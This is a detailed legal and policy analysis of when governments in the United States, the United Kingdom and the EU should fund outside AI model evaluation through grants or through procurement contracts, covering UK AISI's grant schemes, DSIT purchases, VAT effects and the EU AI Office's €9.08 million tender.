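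These figures are a poor guide to disputes over whether an award should have been a contract. They mostly concern ordinary purchases, and the most common reasons for upholding a protest were that the agency had misjudged a bid's technical merit or price, or had wrongly rejected the bid.

One agency, the Air Force, refused to follow GAO's advice that year. It had bought satellite terminals for about $180 million from a company whose product lacked a required certification. A rival had offered certified terminals for about $300 million. GAO upheld the rival's protest, but the rival had filed too late after its debriefing (the meeting at which an agency explains its decision) to trigger the automatic stay, so the winner had kept working. The Air Force then said that starting again would cost too much and harm national security. It agreed to reimburse the rival for the protest but not for preparing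 its bid.

The benchmark company could also win its protest without changing the award. When GAO chooses a remedy, it considers how much of the work is finished, what a change would cost the government and how urgent the need is. If a university had already written most of the benchmark, GAO might leave the award in place and tell NIST to use a contract next time. GAO did this with HUD's technical advice award in 1982.

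Courts can order an agency to stop, but may give it time to change. The trial judge in *Hymas* barred the Fish and Wildlife Service from making new farming agreements at the two refuges until it complied with procurement law, and ordered it to end six multi-year agreements after the 2014 farming season. The orders did not stand, because the appeals court held that cooperative agreements are outside the trial court's bid protest power, according to FindLaw's *Hymas v. US* (2016).

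### Audits and money already spent

An inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog, can examine an award long after the protest deadline. EPA made its cooperative agreement for the University of Kansas conference in 1989, and GAO was still dealing with the consequences in 1997. The inspector general can criticize the choice of instrument and recommend changes, but cannot cancel the award.

GAO also audits federal programs, but a late protester cannot use that audit role to get its case heard. The company in the Syria case tried, and GAO replied that the lawyers who decide protests do not carry out audits.

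An evaluator that spent its grant as the award allowed has a fairly strong argument for keeping the money, because the agency chose the wrong instrument. The costs most at risk are those that a contract could not have covered, such as the guests' travel in the Kansas case, though GAO did not require repayment even in that case.

The evaluator is more likely to lose money it has not yet spent. If NIST ended a two-year award after ten months and held a competition for a contract, the university could recover its allowable costs to date but might have to dismiss staff it had hired. NIST might also need a different source of funds for the contract if Congress had provided the original money only for grants.

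### How likely a challenge is in a small market

Few companies can test frontier models, but the stockpile dispute suggests that an agency could still face a protest. Only three companies competed for those warehouses, and the Federal Circuit thought it a "near certainty" that the largest would protest again if it lost. Each contract was worth millions of dollars and lasted for years, so a losing company had a strong reason to protest.

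Many awards for AI testing are much smaller, and a protest could use up much of the profit on an order the size of SecureBio's. An evaluator may also hesitate to challenge an agency that could give it future work. Universities and many nonprofits may prefer a grant anyway.

The leading rulings on disguised purchases concern subjects such as housing aid and farmland, so a company contesting an AI testing award would have to argue by analogy. This makes the outcome harder to predict and a protest over a small award less attractive.

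A challenge is more likely if an award is large, lasts several years and excludes companies that sell the same service. An agency is probably most open to challenge when it moves work from a contract to a grant. If NIST replaced Analygence's order for cybersecurity tasks with a cooperative agreement under which a university wrote similar tasks, Analygence would lose business and could cite its old statement of work as evidence that NIST was still making a purchase.

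## Making the choice in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the 1977 Act. When the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) pays an outside evaluator, officials have to consult procurement law, the government's grant rules, subsidy law and tax law, each of which distinguishes grants from contracts for its own purposes. For example, a research contract can fall outside the duty to hold a competition and still be subject to value added tax (VAT). UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signs its contracts and grant agreements.

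### What counts as a public contract

Section 3 of the *Procurement Act 2023* defines a public contract as one that supplies goods, services or works to a public body "for pecuniary interest", reaches a threshold value and is not exempt. The body must normally hold a competition for it. In the 2024 text of the Act, the threshold for a central department buying services was £138,760, but the government has since revised the figures.

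A contract differs from a grant mainly in being for "pecuniary interest". In its *Guidance on Covered Procurement* (2024), the Cabinet Office describes the phrase as more precise than "consideration" and aimed at contracts "made with profit in mind". It adds that the Act is not intended to cover grants or other purely compensatory arrangements.

A literal reading of this guidance is doubtful. It would put every nonprofit evaluator that charges only its costs outside the Act, but the phrase comes from EU law, under which a payment that only covers costs can be enough. DSIT has itself signed a procurement contract with a nonprofit, the Canadian research institute Mila. The guidance is also not binding, although the judge in *Parkingeye v Velindre University Trust* found Cabinet Office guidance persuasive, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins.

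The firm thinks the 2023 Act left in place the older approach of looking at the substance of each arrangement. It would ask whether the money does more than reimburse costs, who benefits, and whether the funder can claim damages or only get its money back. A council is giving a grant when it helps a care home make general improvements, but it is buying a service when it pays the home to look after residents whom the council has a legal duty to care for. This approach is fairly close to the American principal-purpose test.

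The Scottish Government's *Grant funding and procured goods and services contracts* uses a simpler criterion, which is that grant money delivers something "to someone other than the public authority itself". On its own, this would class too many arrangements as grants, because the care in the second example also goes to someone other than the council. An official who pays a university to test models for developers should therefore also ask whether UK AISI had already taken on that work.

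### Research that needs no competition

The *Procurement Act 2023* exempts contracts for research and development services if the public body intends the services to benefit the public and the contract includes no goods or works. The exemption covers basic research, research aimed at a particular objective, the development of new or much improved products and services, and prototypes.

A study of why a model's scores vary between runs would fairly easily qualify as research, and building a new kind of hacking test probably would too. Running an established test on ten models is harder to call research. DSIT could argue that each run generates technical knowledge about a model, but by that reasoning, routine laboratory testing of almost anything would be exempt too.

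The public benefit condition is also unclear. The statute refers only to what the public body intends, so UK AISI could say that all its testing is for the public. But the government's *Guidance: Exempted Contracts* gives the example of programs that benefit the whole market and "for which the authority itself has no requirements". A private benchmark that UK AISI needs for its own tests fits the statute better than it fits that example.

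A contract that combines research with routine testing loses the exemption entirely if the testing is its main purpose and DSIT could reasonably buy the testing separately. In deciding whether separate purchase is reasonable, DSIT can consider the practical and financial consequences of having two contracts.

Where the exemption applies, an official who wants a particular research team and needs its results can sign a contract with that team directly. This removes one of the main temptations to misuse a grant.

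Another exemption covers contracts that a public body decides to keep outside the rules in the interests of national security. The guidance mentions that this can include cyber security, and strongly advises keeping a written record of the reasons for using the exemption. A test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon might qualify, but a public body could not use the exemption just to save time or money.

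### The government's own grant rules

Departments must also follow the Cabinet Office's *GovS 015* (2021), the government's standard for grants, and HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, its general handbook on spending. The supporting *Guidance for General Grants* (2025) tells departments to assess whether a grant is the right way to achieve their aim when designing a scheme. It has no equivalent of section 6303 to specify when a grant is the wrong choice. Departments can depart from the detailed requirements if they record a justification.

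Under *Competition for Funding* (2026), departments should by default hold a competition for grants, including those for AI model evaluation, and need a strong, approved justification for going straight to one recipient. Since April 2023, they have also had to advertise most competed schemes on a public website, Find a Grant.

The payment rules are stricter than in the United States, where grant recipients normally get advances. *Grant Agreements* (2026), citing *Managing Public Money*, tells departments to avoid paying up front unless they can fully justify it. A small evaluator may therefore have to pay for staff and computing from its own reserves.

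The government also needs a legal power to make a grant. The standard agreement that DSIT published for the Alignment Project, one of UK AISI's grant schemes, relies on section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965.

### When support becomes a subsidy

The Subsidy Control Act 2022, in force since January 2023, limits support that gives an enterprise an economic advantage it could not have obtained on commercial terms. A nonprofit can be an enterprise for this purpose if it sells services, such as testing developers' models for a fee, even if its aims are charitable.

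DSIT's Alignment Project agreement requires that the funded work involve no economic activity and not subsidize the recipient's other business. A nonprofit that spends its grant on model-testing software and then uses the software in paid work for a developer may have broken that condition, and DSIT could demand the money back. A contract at a market price largely avoids this problem because the evaluator gets no more than its service is worth.

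### A £200,000 payment and VAT

VAT applies to a payment for a service but not to a true grant. *VAT Supply and Consideration*, a manual from the UK tax authority, HMRC, tells staff to consider what the funder gets in return rather than what the payment is called. A legal power to make grants suggests that the payment is a grant, while a public tender suggests a purchase, but neither is conclusive.

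Suppose DSIT offers £200,000 to a VAT-registered British nonprofit, which will spend £60,000 of it on computing, including £10,000 of VAT at the standard 20 percent rate. Suppose also that the nonprofit cannot reclaim that £10,000 if the payment is a true grant for noncommercial research.

| | True grant | Contract at £200,000 plus VAT | "Grant" that turns out to pay for a service |
|---|---|---|---|
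| DSIT pays | £200,000 | £240,000 | £200,000 |
| VAT the nonprofit owes on the payment | £0 | £40,000 | £33,333 |
| VAT it reclaims on computing | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Left after paying for computing | £140,000 | £150,000 | £116,667 |

The last column depends on a clause in DSIT's agreement that treats the grant as including any VAT due. If DSIT chose the wrong instrument and VAT turns out to be due, DSIT owes nothing more and the nonprofit bears the cost. One-sixth of the £200,000 is then tax, and the nonprofit has £23,333 less for its researchers than it planned. It could also lose the reclaimed £10,000, because the grant does not cover VAT that a recipient can recover.

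Under an ordinary contract, the extra £40,000 goes to the Treasury, so it costs the government as a whole nothing. But unless DSIT can recover the money, it comes out of DSIT's budget, which gives officials a reason, unrelated to the purpose of the work, to prefer a grant.

### What UK AISI has bought

The largest of three recent purchases was from Rethink Priorities UK, a research organization. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records a contract concluded on July 1, 2025, with an initial estimated value of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. The notice does not explain the difference. The buyer was the purchasing team that DSIT shares with the energy department.

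A contract was the right choice, although the word "partner" in the title might suggest a grant. The stated purpose is to help UK AISI deliver research and evaluations for decision-makers, which is a service UK AISI needs. DSIT made the award through a standing purchasing system for AI suppliers and received 18 bids. It gave 70 percent of the marks for quality, 20 percent for price and 10 percent for social value.

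Mila's contract concerns the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks, and not the testing of particular models. UK AISI runs the report's secretariat. In *International Resource* (2025), published on April 23, DSIT announced that it would pay Mila £720,000 to find, employ and pay the report's writers and production staff. The figure is the same with and without VAT, possibly because Mila is in Canada and foreign suppliers often do not add British VAT to their invoices.

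DSIT held no competition. Its main reason was that ministers had appointed Yoshua Bengio, who then led Mila, to chair the report, and that the writers had to be accountable to him. It also cited Mila's expertise and work on the earlier reports.

The continuity argument is fairly good, since a new organization would have had to recruit a team for a report due within months. The accountability argument is weaker, because another employer could have signed a contract requiring the writers to take direction from the chair, and the government had itself created the special relationship when it appointed him.

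The smallest purchase is also the least explained. On October 2, 2025, DSIT paid the French organization SaferAI £63,542.92 to review UK AISI's methods of assessing risk. DSIT's *Justification* (2025) records one bid and an "absence of competition for technical reasons", without naming those reasons. Several organizations study AI risk assessment, so the claim needs more support. But the value was less than half the 2024 threshold, so the 2023 Act would probably not have required a full competition. A grant would have been unsuitable because the review was for UK AISI's own use.

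### What UK AISI supports with grants

UK AISI has run three main grant schemes.

| Scheme | Amount per project | Who could apply | What recipients must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Up to £200,000 | UK organizations, with up to 30 percent for foreign partners | Present work at regular meetings, share findings and release any software as open source |
| Challenge Fund | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits in any country | Report against milestones and attend progress meetings |
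| Alignment Project | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | Deliver agreed outputs, report on them regularly and submit a final report |

The systemic safety scheme is the least like a purchase of model tests. It supports research on how society and infrastructure can cope with AI, such as its use in health care or the media. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) contrasts this research with work on the models themselves. UK AISI made the final selection, but recipients own what they produce. The scheme funded 20 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

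The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million, according to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*. The fund is closer to UK AISI's daily work, because its subjects include preventing misuse of AI and stopping attackers from getting past a model's safeguards. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the money, and a UK AISI "research sponsor" helps shortlisted applicants improve their plans.

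The Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend and keeping them under control. It began with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 its funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and it had made its first 60 awards in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

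Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*, the scheme covers all of a project's eligible costs, including overheads, for work lasting four to six months. Companies can also apply, on additional terms.

### Whether the grants are really purchases

Parts of DSIT's standard agreement for the Alignment Project resemble a contract for services. A table links each month's payment to deliverables, and DSIT pays only after the recipient has done the work. DSIT can change the project's scope by giving reasonable written notice, but the recipient may not change it. DSIT also gets a free, permanent license to copy, publish and sell what the researchers produce.

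A critic could also point out that the Alignment Project agreement has, to some degree, three features that the law firm Gowling WLG associates with contracts: specific outputs, active management by the authority, and direct benefits such as intellectual property or access to specialists.

For the Challenge Fund, the critic would rely more on the subject matter. In its notice for the fund, DSIT (2025) promised money to address gaps in UK AISI's priority research areas. UK AISI also told applicants that their work "could be applied to real world model testing". If a university used a £200,000 grant to build the hacking test that UK AISI was missing, DSIT would have received much the same thing as it buys from contractors and spent more than the 2024 threshold.

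The case for calling both schemes grants is stronger, at least as DSIT designed them. Researchers propose their own projects in response to a broad call, and under the Alignment Project agreement they own the results. DSIT covers costs and pays no profit. If a project fails, DSIT can stop paying or recover money, but the agreement does not let it claim the value of the research it did not get. Demanding terms are also weaker evidence of a purchase than they used to be. Trowers & Hamlins observes that grant agreements in general have become more robust and focus more on performance.

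DSIT's power to change the work is the weakest point in that case. The Cabinet Office's guidance on grant agreements expects the funder and the recipient to negotiate later changes, whereas DSIT's agreement lets it change the work alone. Dropping a task that has become pointless would be ordinary supervision. But if DSIT used this power to order tests of a newly released model for a ministerial briefing, it would be buying a service under a grant, and the research team could face the tax bill in the last column of the VAT table.

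### How quickly each route works

The Mila contract shows that a purchase without competition still takes time. DSIT published its first notice on April 23, 2025 and decided on the award on May 19. Its second *International Resource* notice (2025) then set a standstill period of eight working days, during which DSIT could not sign the contract. The earliest signing date was June 2, 40 days after the first notice.

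UK AISI promised Challenge Fund applicants a decision within 12 weeks of applying. Its estimates for the separate stages add up to eight to ten weeks, including about two weeks to refine the proposal with a research sponsor.

The Alignment Project was slower. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* scheduled funding decisions for November 2025, 98 to 112 days after applications opened on July 30. The government announced the first awards on February 20, 2026, 205 days after applications opened, although recipients may have heard earlier. Applications are now closed, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar program in 2026 as unlikely.

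As in the United States, urgent tests of a new model would need in-house staff or an existing contract. The contract with Rethink Priorities could be used if its terms allow urgent requests. The notice for that contract gives the date it was entered into but not the date bidding began, so readers can't tell from it how long the competition took.

### What DSIT can control

Under a contract, DSIT has much the same control as an American agency, but under a grant it has given itself powers that an American agency would not normally have. It can change the scope, redefine the performance measures after a review, and require the recipient to fix poor delivery. Either side can end an Alignment Project grant with 30 working days' notice, so a university that disliked a new instruction could leave after that period.

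DSIT's control over publication is less clear. Its agreement lets a research grant cover the cost of publishing results, but it also requires the recipient to keep DSIT's confidential information secret, which it defines to include material the parties develop during the project. The researchers own their results, so they have a good argument that the results are not DSIT's information. A university that expects to publish should have this written into the agreement.

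Conflicts of interest get more attention under a contract than under a grant. Part 5 of the *Procurement Act 2023* requires public bodies to identify and mitigate them, and DSIT confirmed in its first notice about Mila that it had prepared a conflicts assessment. For a grant, DSIT relies largely on the recipient to have adequate procedures.

### Challenging the choice

A supplier that thinks DSIT has disguised a purchase as a grant can sue in the High Court under the 2023 Act. It must show that DSIT broke the Act's rules and that the breach caused it loss or risks doing so. It generally has 30 days to sue from when it knew, or should have known, of the problem. If it sues and notifies DSIT before a standstill period ends, DSIT cannot sign the contract until the court allows it or the case ends.

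A grant has no such standstill, so a rival may not learn of the award until the work has begun. An applicant that accepts the award is a genuine grant but objects to how DSIT chose the winner normally has to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision was lawful. A competitor can challenge an unlawful subsidy in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, and the recipient may have to repay the money.

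Criticism of how British public bodies fund AI has so far concerned purchases more than grants. *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026), by the campaign group Good Law Project, counted more than 280 AI contracts awarded without a competitive process since Labour took office in July 2024. The group argued that such deals put taxpayers' money and people's privacy at risk, and reported that the Cabinet Office had not explained why there were so many.

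The figures are weak evidence about UK AISI, because they cover AI purchases of every kind by departments, councils and other public bodies. The group itself says the law did not require a tender for 60 percent of the contracts. For those, its complaint amounts to an objection to the thresholds and exemptions Parliament set. More than a third of the contracts were direct awards or had no published call for competition, and these deserve more scrutiny.

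DSIT's notice for the Rethink Priorities contract also uses the heading for awards made without a published call, even though 18 suppliers bid for it. (Good Law Project's data exclude long-term agreements with approved suppliers, so this contract may not be among the 280.) Judging whether DSIT avoided competition therefore requires checking the number of bids and the reasons given, as well as the heading. On that basis, the SaferAI notice is the hardest of the three to defend, though it involved the least money.

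A challenge to one of UK AISI's grants would most likely come from a company that could not apply. The Challenge Fund was open only to universities and nonprofits, so a commercial evaluator would have a plausible complaint if DSIT used a £200,000 grant from the fund to get a benchmark that UK AISI needed for its own tests.

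## Making the choice in the European Union

EU law, from which Britain took the phrase "pecuniary interest", has two sets of rules on public money. The AI Office and other EU institutions follow the Financial Regulation, which covers grants and contracts paid for from the EU budget. A public authority in a member state follows national procurement law, which must implement Directive 2014/24/EU. The directive covers only contracts, so a national authority that wants to make a grant must check its country's grant rules and the EU's limits on state aid.

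### When a national authority is buying

The directive applies to written contracts "for pecuniary interest" under which a supplier provides works, products or services, as Goudie explains in *Public contracts* (2018). The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, takes that phrase to mean that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets, according to LexisNexis' *Meaning of ‘contracts for pecuniary interest’* (2023). When a central government body buys services, the full rules apply above a threshold of about €140,000.

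Recital 4, in the directive's introduction, adds that the "mere financing" of an activity, particularly through grants, does not usually count as procurement. It notes that grant recipients often have to repay money they do not use as intended. But it also says that an authority can acquire a service by benefiting from it, without owning anything afterward. A ministry therefore can't turn a purchase into a grant just by letting the evaluator keep the copyright in a test.

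### Free supplies that counted as a contract

The leading case on disguised funding concerns a radioactive tracer that hospitals use in medical scans. Public health bodies in the Italian region of Veneto arranged to get it from a private hospital without holding a competition. They would pay €180 per delivery but nothing for the tracer, and the region gave the hospital money to make it. IBA Molecular, a commercial supplier, objected.

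In *IBA Molecular Italy Srl contro Azienda ULSS n. 3 e altri* (2018), the authorities argued that the hospital received no direct payment for the tracer and that Italian law treated the hospital as part of the public health system. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected both arguments. The region had earmarked all the funding for making a product that the hospital would supply free to public bodies, which was enough to make the arrangement a contract for pecuniary interest. Mondaq's *European court clarifies the application of procurement rules to healthcare* concludes that authorities cannot avoid the procurement rules by calling a payment "funding". The law firm Bevan Brittan (2018) stresses that the Court looked at the whole arrangement, including the related grant.

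Suppose a health ministry gives a university €600,000 to test medical chatbots and send the reports free of charge to 12 public hospitals. Under the reasoning in *IBA Molecular*, this is a procurement contract even though the ministry doesn't use the reports itself. The American rule on intermediaries leads to much the same result.

If the ministry instead funded the university's own study of chatbot reliability, and the hospitals read the published findings like everyone else, the payment would look like mere financing, because the university would not owe any hospital a report. A project is harder to classify if the university spends most of the money on its own study but also promises the hospitals 12 short reports. In the Court's case, the region had earmarked all the funding for the free supplies, so the ruling does not settle how much of the money has to pay for such supplies.

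### Exchanges without money

In a public contract, the authority must owe the supplier something in return, though not necessarily money. In a 2020 case, a Slovenian company bid zero euros for a public contract and argued that winning would still bring it new users and a reference for later bids. Bevan Brittan's *How to respond to a tender priced at zero* reports the Court's view that payment can take other forms but both sides must have obligations, and that the hope of future business did not oblige the authority to do anything. An AI developer that lets a national testing body try its model for free, and gets only goodwill in return, is therefore probably not performing a public contract.

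Sharing test software is riskier. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Informatikgesellschaft für Software-Entwicklung (ISE) mbH v Stadt Köln* (2020), the state of Berlin had given the city of Cologne software for coordinating fire services. Cologne paid nothing, but a linked agreement required each side to share any modules it later added. The Court treated this as an exchange, so two national AI testing bodies that swap evaluation software on similar terms could also have a public contract. They might not need to hold a competition if they meet the conditions of the directive's exemption for genuine cooperation between public authorities.

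### Research that others can use

Under Article 14, the directive covers research and development services only if the authority alone gets the benefits, for use in its own affairs, and pays the whole cost. If either condition is not met, the authority does not have to follow the directive's procedures.

A benchmark that a ministry orders, pays for and keeps to itself meets both conditions, so the ministry normally has to hold a competition. If any laboratory may use the benchmark, or the evaluator pays a real share of the cost, the contract is outside the directive. The introduction to the directive warns against fictitious sharing of results and purely symbolic contributions. It also says that the rules still apply when the evaluator publishes an account of the work but the authority keeps the exclusive right to use the results.

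The Article 14 exclusion depends more on facts that outsiders can check than the British exemption does, which depends largely on what the public body intends. But routine testing is as hard to fit into the exclusion as into the British exemption, because Article 14 refers to a list of procurement codes for research services, and routine testing has its own codes.

### State aid

A national authority that makes a proper grant may still break the rules on state aid, the EU counterpart of Britain's subsidy rules. As in Britain, paying the market price for a service avoids the problem, and Lexxion's *The Private Acquirer Test* explains that this holds even when the authority pursues a public policy goal. Aid of up to €300,000 over three years is exempt. Money that the Commission alone controls and pays from the EU budget is not state aid, because it does not come from a member state.

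An arrangement approved under the state aid rules can still be a procurement contract. In a case about a Slovak football stadium (C-28/23), the state gave the builder a grant and promised to buy the stadium if the builder wished. The Commission had approved the aid, but in October 2024 the Court held that the agreements together could be a public works contract. A ministry that gives an evaluator a grant to build a test, and promises in another agreement to buy the finished test, should expect a court to read the two agreements together.

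In *Expanding the Scope of EU Public Procurement Law*, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells (2025) proposes removing "pecuniary interest" from the definition of a public contract. That could bring many unpaid arrangements under the procurement rules, and it would make the boundary with grants depend on something other than exchange.

### The law that may replace the directive

On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed a Public Procurement Act to replace this directive and two related ones. The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state without national implementing laws. Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026) reproduces the Commission's announcement. The Act would cut the number of procurement procedures from five to three and give buyers more freedom to negotiate. A new "innovation procedure" would let an authority develop and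 then acquire something not yet on the market, a description that fits many AI tests fairly well. Quality would normally count for at least 30 percent in choosing a winner, but an authority could depart from this minimum if it explained how else it would ensure quality.

The proposal also includes a "European preference", subject to the EU's international commitments, which might make it harder for some foreign evaluators to win national contracts.

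The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to negotiate and adopt a text before any of this becomes law. The AI Office's own purchases would change less, because the proposal's title does not list the Financial Regulation among the laws it would amend. However, that regulation takes its thresholds from the directive.

### Grants and contracts from the EU budget

The EU's Financial Regulation, recast in 2024, defines a grant as "a financial contribution by way of donation". Procurement is the acquisition of works, supplies, services or property through a contract. A public contract is for pecuniary interest, meaning that an institution pays a price to obtain something.

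A grant can support either a project that helps achieve an EU policy objective (an action grant) or the running costs of a body whose aims support an EU policy (an operating grant). These purposes are broad, and almost any AI safety project could fit the first. The requirement that a grant be a donation is a tighter limit, because an institution that pays for a service it needs is not donating the money.

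The regulation has no direct equivalent of section 6303 of the American 1977 Act, which sets out when an agency must use a contract. The closest rule covers communication work but not testing. Under it, an institution may make a grant if procurement "is not appropriate due to the nature of activities".

Two financial conditions make EU grants unattractive for commissioned work:

- **Co-financing.** The grant normally cannot provide all the money a project needs. The recipient has to find the rest from its own funds, income from the project or other donors.
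- **No profit.** A grant must not produce a profit for the recipient. The rule does not apply to projects run by nonprofits or to grants of €60,000 or less.

Suppose a company spends €500,000 building a public test of AI agents and receives a grant for 80 percent of the cost, or €400,000. During the project it earns €150,000 by running the test for customers. Its receipts are €550,000, which leaves a surplus of €50,000. The Commission can recover 80 percent of that surplus, or €40,000. A nonprofit in the same position could keep the whole surplus, but it would still need to show at the start how it would fund the €100,000 that the grant doesn't cover.

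Overheads can also be a problem. The official in charge may allow a flat rate of up to 7 percent of a project's eligible direct costs, but a higher rate requires a reasoned Commission decision. The standard American rate is 15 percent.

### The AI Office's €9.08 million tender

The largest EU purchase of AI model testing so far is probably the AI Office's tender for technical help with enforcing the AI Act. Evaluators could bid for any lot separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

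| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Offensive hacking | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination or threats to free speech | €1.2 million |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

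The first five lots have similar tasks. In each, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model might cause harm and how much risk is too much. It then builds new evaluation tools, which stay private to the Commission, and fits existing public tests into the same framework. It also writes a standard procedure for risk assessments and briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

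The European Commission also asked for services on demand, including red-teaming and "uplift studies", which measure how much an AI model helps people carry out a harmful task. This lets the Office order work it could not describe in detail when it wrote the tender.

### Who won

FAR.AI leads the consortium for Lot 1, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners. As subcontractors, GovAI handles threat modeling, Nemesys Insights provides expertise in weapons risks, and Equistamp engineers the tests. The work lasts three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming on Lot 4 as a subcontractor to another bidder, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*.

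Technopolis Group, a research and consulting firm, won the work on sociotechnical risks, which matches Lot 5. It is working with the Dutch research organization TNO, Algorithm Audit, WIK-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs until the end of 2028.

On November 5, 2026, Capgemini (2026) announced that the Commission had chosen it to lead a third consortium, which will assess the cyber risks of advanced AI models. Its partners are the consulting firm Wavestone and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) lists the consortium's tasks as modeling the risks of offensive hacking, building evaluation tools, designing compliance methods and carrying out assessments on demand.

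This is probably Lot 2 of the same tender, because the buyer is the same and the tasks match the tender's almost item by item. The nine-month gap after FAR.AI's announcement could mean that this is a new purchase modeled on the old one. But the Commission might also have awarded Lot 2 late or repeated the competition, or Capgemini might have waited to publicize its win.

A consortium of specialist research groups won Lot 1, while consulting firms lead the sociotechnical work and the hacking work. These results only partly match a complaint from July 2025, when SamuelK, who worked for a company that helps bidders, had said that AI tenders kept going to the same consultants, who knew the paperwork but not the subject. Subcontracting also gave smaller groups a way to take part. SamuelK advised organizations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and noted that the rules on which countries'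 organizations may bid do not apply to subcontractors.

### Why the Commission signed contracts

The money came from the Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). That program supports the spread of digital technology and can fund both grants and procurement, so the source of the money did not determine which one was used.

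The tender notice does not separately explain the choice of procurement, but its description of the work makes the reason fairly clear. It cites the AI Office's powers under the AI Act and says the Office wants contractors' help "to carry out these enforcement tasks". The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models "on its behalf". The Commission was getting a service for its own work, and a grant, which is a donation, would be a poor fit for obtaining private evaluation tools.

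A grant would also have attracted few applicants. Under the co-financing rule, evaluators would have had to pay part of the cost of enforcing the Commission's law, and a company such as Capgemini could not have earned a profit. Those still willing to apply might have included well-funded allies of the developers, whom the Commission would least want to do the testing.

There is some case for a grant, because FAR.AI calls its work "technical safety research" and better models of how AI could help someone build a weapon might be useful to many laboratories. The Commission, however, classified the purchase as evaluation consultancy rather than research, and wanted the thresholds and procedures for its own assessments. A separate grant could support open work on the same subject, provided the evaluator did not charge the same cost to both the grant and the contract, since the Financial Regulation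 forbids paying for a cost twice.

### A grant for testing facilities

Digital Europe has also used grants to pay for AI testing. Since 2023 it has co-funded four groups of testing and experimentation facilities, for AI in health care, farming, manufacturing and cities. Their combined budget is about €220 million over five years, and the program pays roughly half. A small company with an AI system for spotting crop disease, for example, can try it on a working farm before selling it.

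A grant suits these facilities because the companies use the results and the Commission does not need them for its own decisions. Co-financing is also reasonable because member states want facilities for their own industries, though their half of the money can raise state aid questions. If the AI Office needed one of the facilities to test a general-purpose model for an investigation, it would be buying a service and should use a procurement contract for that test.

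### How long each route takes

The Commission published its notice in April 2025, and MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the tender on May 2.

| Date | Event | Days since May 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| July 17, 2025 | BABL AI reports that the call is open | 76 |
| August 25, 2025 | Deadline for bids | 115 |
| January 2026 | Technopolis holds its first meeting on the project | 244 to 274 |
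| February 3, 2026 | FAR.AI announces its selection | 277 |
| November 5, 2026 | Capgemini announces its selection | 552 |

None of the winners gives a signing date. But a contractor may not start before the contract is signed, so the Commission must have signed with Technopolis by its first meeting in January, about five months after the deadline for bids and nine months after the tender became public. The Commission could not sign straight after deciding who won, because for contracts above the threshold it must wait ten days after telling the bidders the result electronically.

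For a grant, the Financial Regulation gives the Commission up to six months after the application deadline to tell applicants the result, and three more to sign the agreements. The Commission can exceed both limits in exceptional cases. Together, these planning limits allow nine months, which is longer than the five months the sociotechnical lot took, but a simple grant competition could finish well within them.

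The Commission can make a grant without a competition in an emergency, or when the work requires a particular kind of body because of its technical competence or high degree of specialization. The second exception might fit a study that only one or two groups could do, if no open call already covered the subject and the Commission justified the exception in the award decision. A grant can also pay for a project that began before the agreement was signed, if the applicant shows that the project had to start by then. None of these exceptions lets the Commission use a grant for a test that the Commission itself needs.

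### Changing the work

When a worrying model comes out, the AI Office can use the on-demand services in its new contracts, within the contracts' terms and budget. Buying more than that is harder. The Commission can raise a contract's price by up to 50 percent without a new competition, or €1 million on a €2 million contract, if it could not have foreseen the need. But a new model release is hard to call unforeseeable in this field. Under the same 50 percent limit, the Commission can also add necessary services when only the original contractor can technically provide them and changing contractors would duplicate substantial costs. In either case, it may not change the subject of the contract. It could therefore ask the contractor that studies hacking to test another model, but probably not to start studying manipulation.

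Before awarding a contract, the Commission must check that bidders have no "professional conflicting interests", meaning other work that could keep them from doing the job impartially. This requirement is a serious obstacle for an evaluator that also tests models for their developers.

A grant agreement describes the project and the expected results, and the final amount depends on the Commission's approval of the final report. The Commission has less room to redirect the work, because an amendment may not call the original award into question or treat other applicants unfairly. If researchers won a competition to build a public benchmark, the Commission could not later turn it into a private test for the AI Office, because other applicants might have offered something better for that purpose.

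### Challenging the choice

A losing bidder for an AI Office contract can ask for the winner's name, the price and the advantages of the winning bid. It can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months. During the ten-day wait before the contract is signed, the bidder can also seek an urgent order, though the court seldom grants one. A rejected grant applicant also gets reasons and can go to the same court, but the rules on grants don't require a waiting period.

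A company that thinks the Commission should have held a tender instead of awarding a grant has a harder case, because it must first show that the grant decision concerns it directly and individually. This is difficult if it never applied for the grant.

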